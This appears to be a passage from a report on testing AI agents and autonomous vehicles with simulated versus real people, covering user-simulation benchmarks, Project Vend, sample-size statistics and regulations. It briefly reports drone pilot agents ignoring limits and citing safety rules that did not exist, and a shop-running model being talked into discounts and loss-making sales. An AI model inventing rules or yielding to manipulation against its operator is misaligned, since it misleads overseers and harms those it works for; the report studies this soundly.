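Software can also play the person who supervises the system. *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* (Volkova, MODSIM World 2026) presents a testbed for drone missions in which three software agents act as pilot, navigator and photographer. It represents the human operator by properties such as expertise, vigilance and trust in the AI. An experiment changes one property of the operator, the agents or the environment, keeps the rest constant, and compares the two resulting groups of missions. A program then scores the event logs for ten kinds of risk.

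The first results, with the language model Gemma-4, covered 22 comparisons. Only three reached significance testing, and none of these concerned a property of the operator. Fuel level reduced the risk of a missed anomaly by 160.7 per cent and increased the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7 per cent. The state of communications reduced the risk of inadequate supervision by 8 per cent. An ordinary risk cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the score must measure something else, which the abstract does not explain.

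The more useful findings are about the agents. Some pilots ignored the navigator's limits to take a shorter route. Others followed the route but positioned the drone where the photographer could not take the pictures, and sometimes justified this by citing safety rules that did not exist. Testers can look for such faults in the logs whether or not the simulated operator is realistic.

The abstract mentions no comparison with real operators, and the Georgia Tech surveillance experiment suggests why that comparison would matter. A simulated operator who notices a problem whenever "vigilance" is high would have stepped in where some participants did not. To reproduce the participants' behaviour, the modeller would already need to know that people can watch a screen and still miss the failure.

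### The same tasks with real and simulated customers

Customer-service software agents provide much better evidence, because researchers have given the same tasks to real and simulated users. Two studies used τ-bench, a test for these agents. A language model normally plays a user who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent has to follow the company's rules and update its records. A run passes if the final records match the expected ones.

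Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and succeeded in 77.8 per cent with the most favourable model. A developer who relied on that model would see a failure rate of 22.2 per cent instead of 36.4 per cent, about two-fifths lower.

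The simulated customers were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29 per cent of people's messages. Polite phrases appeared in 49 per cent of its messages and 15 per cent of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the model gave its details in full sentences, said it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. The person typed a name and a postcode, then a user ID when that failed, and needed eight turns. An agent that deals with simulated customers therefore gets less practice at handling missing or unclear information, which is when a branch for asking again would matter most.

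Real customers may be even harder. The participants were playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the person played it properly, according to an automated judge. In some of the discarded conversations, the participant may have behaved like the confused or impatient customers a company gets.

Making the simulated customers more lifelike was difficult. When the researchers told one model to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale in a trial with 50 tasks. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7 on the same scale. The model became less polite, as intended, but also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as real customers did. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

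In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 of the retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, from none to all five. This selection fixed the average simulated success rate at 50 per cent. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2 per cent, less than five points lower.

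The individual levels differ much more. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8 per cent of the tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, and in only 39 per cent of those it had completed three times out of five. Chance explains part of the first difference, because an agent that completes a task one time in five still has a 33 per cent chance of failing it five times in a row. Some of the tasks that seemed impossible were therefore only hard. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent.

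The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 22 | 11 |
| The user | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

With simulated users, developers would mostly see the agent make mistakes after clear instructions, while with real users they would more often see misunderstandings or partly explained requests. Testers should not dismiss the resulting failures as the customer's fault, just as the HIFuzz team did not simply blame the drone's pilot. An agent that changes an order without clarifying an ambiguous request may have a gap in its logic.

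A single simulated user also hides differences between groups of people. In the American sample, the agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers over 55, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between countries.

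Some evidence supports using simulated users. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to ask the user for missing information, one agent's score hardly changed when different language models played the user (the standard deviation was 2.2 points on one measure and 1.4 on another). The researchers also read 312 of the simulated replies and judged only four to be wrong. A language model can probably answer a clear question from a set of known facts well enough for many tests. But the researchers compared the replies with what they thought a person would say, and each reply can be believable even if the simulated users as a group are far more patient than real ones.

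Simulated users can behave unrealistically without changing an agent's score much. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the user. The most common fault in the simulated users was revealing information too early, which happened 480 times but changed the agent's pass rate by only about four percentage points on average. Straying from the assigned goal happened 134 times and reduced the pass rate by more than 50 points. Testers therefore have to read the conversations as well as compare the scores to judge whether simulated users are realistic.

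The pass rule in τ-bench is another source of uncertainty because its results often differ from how people judge the same conversations. They rated 70.6 per cent of the failed conversations as successful, and a third of the passed ones as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues used the same rule for real and simulated customers, so the comparison is still informative, but neither success rate is a reliable estimate of how many customers would be satisfied.

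### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from the company Andon Labs, gives a language model a simulated vending machine to run. The model orders stock, sets prices and exchanges emails with simulated suppliers. In the original version, a formula calculates how much customers buy based on factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. The best model in the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned 500 dollars into more than 2,000 on average, although some of its runs went badly wrong.

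In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It was a live trial in which real people bought real goods. Employees messaged the model and persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and the shop sold metal cubes at a loss.

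Vending-Bench could not have revealed that the shopkeeper gave in to customers, because its simulated customers had no way to ask for a discount. The comparison is loose, though, because the model, tools and stock also differed. The human customers worked for the company that had made the model and enjoyed provoking it, so their behaviour was closer to a game with rewards than to ordinary shopping. A language model playing a customer who haggles would probably expose the same weakness, but someone would first have to think of letting the simulated customers haggle.

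### Dividing the work between software and participants

Software probably finds more failures per hour than human participants do, although none of the driving or aviation experiments timed the two against each other. No team of people could carry out as many runs as SaFUZZ did. The evidence that software finds the same failures is much weaker, because in the only direct comparisons, which were in customer service, the failures had different causes in different proportions. Researchers have to check case by case whether a simulated failure would happen with real people. Kellin Pelrine did this for KataGo by beating it himself with the attacking program's trick. The four drone failures that SaFUZZ's developers reproduced in flight confirm that the simulator was right about the drone, but they are weaker evidence of whether a pilot would give those commands at those moments.

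| Task | Best done by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every branch and many timings | Software | Needs thousands of runs |
| Finding the worst combination of known behaviours | Guided search | Learns from earlier runs |
| Rechecking known faults after each code change | Software | Needs identical conditions |
| Estimating how often people respond in a certain way | Participants, or recordings of real behaviour | A model only returns the estimate it contains |
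| Checking whether an operator notices a problem | Participants | Depends on attention and understanding |
| Finding behaviour that nobody has modelled | Participants in free or rewarded play | The software cannot yet produce it |

Testers should run the simulation with simulated people before they bring in human participants, so that participants don't spend their time on faults a script could have found. The simulated people should sometimes respond correctly, sometimes late, sometimes in the opposite way and sometimes not at all, even if the testers have to guess how likely each response is. The testers can then group the failures by cause and give participants one situation from each group, without telling them what the simulated person did. If no participant reproduces a failure, the developers should still keep it on their list, because a few participants cannot show that it never happens.

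Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for software agents. Developers use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks with the agents, covering every subject and including both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, developers should not trust the simulated ranking. Zhou and colleagues also advise using one set of human conversations to improve the simulated users and a separate set to check them.

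Aviation developers still involve people after extensive simulation. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers first fly a small number of scripted encounters in controlled airspace, then evaluate the system in normal operations, often with airline pilots. For ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS II on airliners, the second stage lasted nine months and covered flights across the United States.

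Some participants should also play freely, without situations from the search, because otherwise they will mostly confirm what the software has already found. The testers can then count how many of the failures found in free play the search had missed. When a new behaviour turns up, they can add it to the simulated people and search again. If free play still produces failures that the search misses, the testers should improve the simulated people before running another overnight search.

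## How many human runs are needed and what a clean result shows

Free play eventually stops producing new failures. This may mean that the decision logic is sound, or that the testers have done too few runs to find the remaining faults. Testers can use simple arithmetic to work out how many runs a campaign needs and how much evidence a result of "no failures" provides.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

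Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and no run affects another. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each run has a 2 per cent chance of showing the fault (*p* = 0.02), a campaign of 100 runs has an 87 per cent chance of showing it at least once. Reaching 95 per cent takes 149 runs.

| Share of runs with the failure | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for an 80% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
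|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 5% | 14 | 32 | 59 |
| 2% | 35 | 80 | 149 |
| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 |

Testers don't know *p* in advance, so they have to decide which failure rate would be too high to accept and plan enough runs to detect it. Human runs are poorly suited to finding very rare failures, because the 2,995 runs in the table would take about 250 hours at five minutes each.

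Before adding runs, testers can try to raise *p*, which depends on whether the participant does something that reaches the fault, whether the logic then fails, and whether somebody notices. Suppose two drivers in 100 hesitate at the narrow gap in the way that traps the delivery vehicle. If the pass rule catches only half of these standoffs, because some drivers give up and let the vehicle through, the visible failure rate falls to 1 per cent and the campaign needs 299 runs instead of 149. Fixing the pass rule is much cheaper than recruiting people for another 150 runs. Testers can also use prompts to make the hesitation more common. If participants hesitate this way in one run out of five and the pass rule catches every standoff, 14 runs are enough.

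A run count chosen to find one fault is also too low if there are several to find. If five unrelated faults each appear in 2 per cent of runs, 149 runs have only a 78 per cent chance of revealing all five.

### The rule of three

After a campaign without failures, the same formula works in reverse. The tester looks for the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

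$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the formula the rule of three. With no failures in 150 independent runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/150, or 2 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such campaigns would finish without a failure.

The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero or 1.9 per cent. One failure in the 150 runs would have raised the limit to about 3.1 per cent. If the testers then repaired the fault that caused it, they could not count the other 149 runs as clean runs of the repaired system, because those runs tested the old version.

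A limit of 2 per cent can also allow many failures in service. If 100 delivery vehicles each meet ten oncoming cars a day in narrow streets, the clean result would be compatible with up to 20 failures a day. A company might accept that many standoffs, but it could not accept that many collisions.

Showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a million runs would take about three million clean runs. At ten minutes each, that is 57 years of continuous driving. Sparrow and colleagues note that the defence world has long had this problem with explosives and similar materials, where the accepted chance of a catastrophe is typically below one in a million or one in ten million. Engineers establish such limits by analysis, because testing to that level isn't feasible. Sparrow and colleagues recommend a similar "assurance" argument for autonomous systems, which combines all the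 available evidence. Human runs can contribute to that argument but aren't enough on their own.

### Why ten runs by one person count for less than ten people

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but one person's runs tend to resemble each other. Suppose 5 per cent of drivers always hesitate in the way that causes trouble and the rest never do. If 150 different people drive once each, the group will almost certainly include at least one driver who hesitates. With 15 people driving ten times each, there is a 46 per cent chance that the group includes no such driver, in which case all 150 runs will be clean.

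Real habits are less absolute. The *within-person correlation*, ρ, measures how much more alike two runs by the same person are than runs by different people. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each person always produces the same result. The *design effect* shows by how much this shrinks the sample when each person does *m* runs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho \qquad\qquad \text{effective sample} = \frac{\text{total runs}}{\text{design effect}}$$

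With 15 people, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 150 runs therefore give about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 2 to about 7 per cent. The table shows other ways to divide the same 150 runs.

| People | Runs each | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
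| 5 | 30 | 9.7 | 15 | 18% |
| 15 | 10 | 3.7 | 41 | 7% |
| 30 | 5 | 2.2 | 68 | 4% |
| 75 | 2 | 1.3 | 115 | 3% |
| 150 | 1 | 1.0 | 150 | 2% |

Adding more runs with the same 15 people hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 15/0.3 = 50, which leaves the limit near 6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 2 per cent would take 56 people doing ten runs each.

The correlation is the weak point of this calculation, because a campaign without failures gives no information about how failures cluster in people. Testers can take a value from something they did observe, such as how consistently each participant yielded, or from an earlier campaign that had failures. The formula is also approximate here, because statisticians developed it for averages and it is less exact for rare events. A cautious reader can count people instead of runs. Fifteen people without a failure give a limit of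 18 per cent, whatever the correlation. In the HIFuzz drone study, two members of the research team carried out all 29 runs. Even if 29 strangers had each completed one run without a failure, the limit would have been about 10 per cent.

### Runs that cannot give a real-world failure rate

The assumption that *p* stays the same fails because participants learn what to expect from the vehicle. Failures may bunch in the first few runs or, if participants discover how to make the vehicle fail, in the last few, so testers should plot failures against run number before pooling the runs. Each participant's first run is the best evidence about people meeting the vehicle for the first time, while later runs are more informative about people who meet it regularly.

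Prompts and rewards cause a bigger problem, because they make troublesome behaviour more common than it is among the public. The real-world rate of one kind of failure is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{behaviour}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{behaviour})$$

The second factor is the chance of a failure once somebody behaves that way. Prompted runs measure only this factor. If the delivery vehicle gets stuck in 18 of 20 runs with prompted hesitation, the second factor is about 0.9. The failure rate on the street is 0.9 per cent if one driver in 100 hesitates like that, and 0.09 per cent if one in 1,000 does. The 20 runs would look the same in both cases, so testers have to get the first factor from free play or recordings of real traffic.

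Clean prompted runs have the same restriction. If 60 independent prompted runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5 per cent, and it applies only to encounters in which a driver behaves in the prompted way.

Rewarded play doesn't even provide a stable second factor, because participants repeat whatever works and drop what doesn't. It produces a list of faults and a record of how long skilled people searched without finding another. If ten experts fail to break the system in a week, that is encouraging, but no formula converts that result into a failure rate.

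Sparrow and colleagues doubt that sampling can work for autonomous systems. A random sample needs a known population to draw from, and nobody is likely to know how often each combination of surroundings, mission and internal state will occur for these systems. An opponent makes this problem worse. The objection is strongest for claims about a whole vehicle or aircraft. A claim about one narrow street, tested with drivers recruited locally, is much easier to defend but also less useful elsewhere.

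A large number of runs can be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. In a hypothetical report, 30 people did ten runs each, five in free play and five with prompts, without a failure. Those 300 runs suggest an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate. But the developers updated the software after the first 20 people, so only ten people drove against the current version, with 50 free-play runs between them. If the correlation between runs by the same person is 0.3, those 50 are worth about 23 independent runs, and the limit rises to 12 per cent. The runs before the update still provide some evidence if the change was small, but the report would have to explain why the change could not have affected the behaviour in question.

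### Whether people behave in a simulator as they do outside

All these limits describe people in the simulator. To apply them to the street, testers need some reason to think that the same people would behave the same way there. A simulator has *absolute validity* for a measure, such as speed, if people produce the same numbers in it as outside. It has *relative validity* if a change, such as a sharper bend, has a similar effect in both settings, even if the numbers differ. Relative validity is generally easier to achieve and is enough for comparing two versions of the logic, but not for estimating how often people yield on the street.

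The Delft merging experiment illustrates the difference. At its collision rate of about 1 per cent between human drivers, someone who merged onto a motorway twice a day would crash about every seven weeks. That rate is not realistic for real roads, but the comparison between human and automated opponents is still useful because both were tested under the same conditions.

The lack of danger is the usual explanation for why people behave differently in a simulator. A participant who can't be hurt may accept a smaller gap in traffic than they would on the road. But a participant with no appointment to keep may wait more patiently than a commuter. Testers who assume that simulators always make people bolder will therefore sometimes correct their figures in the wrong direction.

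Simulator and real behaviour can differ for reasons other than the simulator itself. Boeing's tests of MCAS left out the cockpit alerts, and the simulated runs in HIFuzz left out the workload of supervising several drones. More realistic graphics would not have corrected either omission.

If motion sickness makes three of the 15 participants stop before their first counted run, the effective sample falls from 41 to 32 and the limit rises from about 7 to 9 per cent. The larger worry is that those who leave may differ from those who stay. Hard braking and sharp turns tend to worsen simulator sickness, so people who drive abruptly may leave first, and the rest may drive gently to avoid feeling ill. A report should state how many people dropped out and keep any runs they completed.

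Participants also tend to do what they think the experimenter wants. A driver at the narrow gap might sit through a two-minute standoff in a laboratory, when on a real street they would have sounded the horn or reversed after 20 seconds. An operator who knows the study is about failures will watch the screen more closely than one on an ordinary night shift. Testers can hide the purpose, as the Delft team did, and ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about.

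The best check is to measure one ordinary behaviour both on a real street and in the simulator. For example, the testers could film 200 encounters between human-driven vans and oncoming cars in a narrow street, then reproduce the street in the simulator with 200 different drivers and a human-driven van. If 85 per cent of oncoming drivers yield on the street and 78 per cent in the simulator, the gap is 7 percentage points, but with samples of this size the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 15. This check can expose a badly misleading simulator, but it can't confirm that a good one is accurate to within a few points. It also doesn't measure how people respond to a van that behaves like no human driver.

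### A wrong turn on a first live flight

Eventually the system has to operate outside the simulator. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes how an American uncrewed combat aircraft first flew under the control of a new "autonomy core", software that the US Air Force wants to use in several types of aircraft. Greg Search, an Air Force test pilot, was there in autumn 2025 to take over if the software needed overriding.

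The aircraft had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a marked area of the map, and the software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside. Search writes that a human or a conventional autopilot would have found this easy, but the aircraft made an inappropriate turn. He commanded it onto a heading that the team had chosen beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision.

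Search does not give the cause of the turn or say what the team had seen in simulation, so the flight doesn't prove that simulation had missed a fault. It does show that a live test of a simple task can still produce a wrong decision, and that the testers were right to have a pilot ready, an expert on call and a safe heading planned. A clean flight would have proved little, because by the formula above, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

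He argues more broadly that operators should classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot barely notices, but the software may start cutting across the corner to cover more ground. Software trained for one mission in a rectangular area might adapt to a different mission more easily than to the same mission in an area of another shape. A hundred clean runs in rectangular areas may therefore be little evidence of how the software will behave in an area with a missing corner.

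Search proposes that simulators give operators a "heatmap" of the software's reliability at each task. The rule of three implies that such a map would need many runs. If testers spread 150 independent runs evenly over ten tasks and none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 18 per cent for each task, although it is 2 per cent for that mixture of tasks. Search also warns that a bug in the latest update can undo any amount of training, and that sensor data may be worse in live missions than in training.

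He adds that such software is valuable partly because it finds solutions its operator did not expect, so a surprising action may be correct. Testers who mark every surprise as a failure will overstate the failure rate, while those who have learned to admire surprises may excuse a real fault. The turn in this case was plainly wrong for the task, but for less obvious cases testers need to write down the pass conditions before the flight.

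### What the rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because a function is inadequate for the situation or because of misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Most gaps in decision logic fall into this category. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown hazardous ones is acceptably low, but they have considerable freedom in how they do this. Free play with participants is one way to look for unknown hazards, and the upper limit from a clean campaign can support the argument that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

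On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They consist of a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, numbered 185 in the final draft, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN Regulations adopted in June normally take effect the following January.

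GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed technical regulation, which would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, a safety case showing that the vehicle can perform the whole driving task, and a way to monitor vehicles after their release. Manufacturers would also have to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. The summary mentions no requirement for human participants in the virtual tests. A manufacturer could presumably use only software-controlled traffic in those tests, so that its vehicles first encountered people on the road.

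EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles accepts simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulation tools are credible. For a claim about how the vehicle deals with other drivers, that credibility ought to cover the behaviour of the simulated drivers as well as the physics of the simulated car.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomy in American weapons but doesn't cover unarmed aircraft or vehicles. It requires weapon systems to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and testing must include an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. A fixed script can't adapt, so the wording favours human opponents or good reactive software. But the directive does not require human participants in simulation, and it calls for automated tools whenever feasible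 to check later software changes.

One of its provisions may require a new round of operational testing for the whole system if developers change which operating states the system can switch between. Adding a transition to close a gap is such a change, so a repair prompted by a human run can make the earlier clean runs insufficient for regulatory as well as statistical purposes.

The 2023 text may be replaced. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline was 3 September 2026, so anyone planning a weapons test should check for a newer version.

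A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), comes closest to requiring people in simulation. It tells testers to connect the live system with virtual and constructive simulation so they can explore failures safely. This would require human participants under the department's 1998 definition of "virtual", but not under its 2025 definition.

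The manual requires testers to consider, as part of the overall evaluation, whether users can predict what the system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. A simulator would be a sensible place to test this, though live exercises could also work. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the department considers its test procedures for them immature. It therefore excludes many of the systems whose reactions to people are hardest to predict.

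The manual directs testers validating a simulation to focus on how faithfully it represents the system and its environment. It does not call for the same check on the participants, so testers could fully validate the simulator and still not know whether operators under fire would act as they did in the test.
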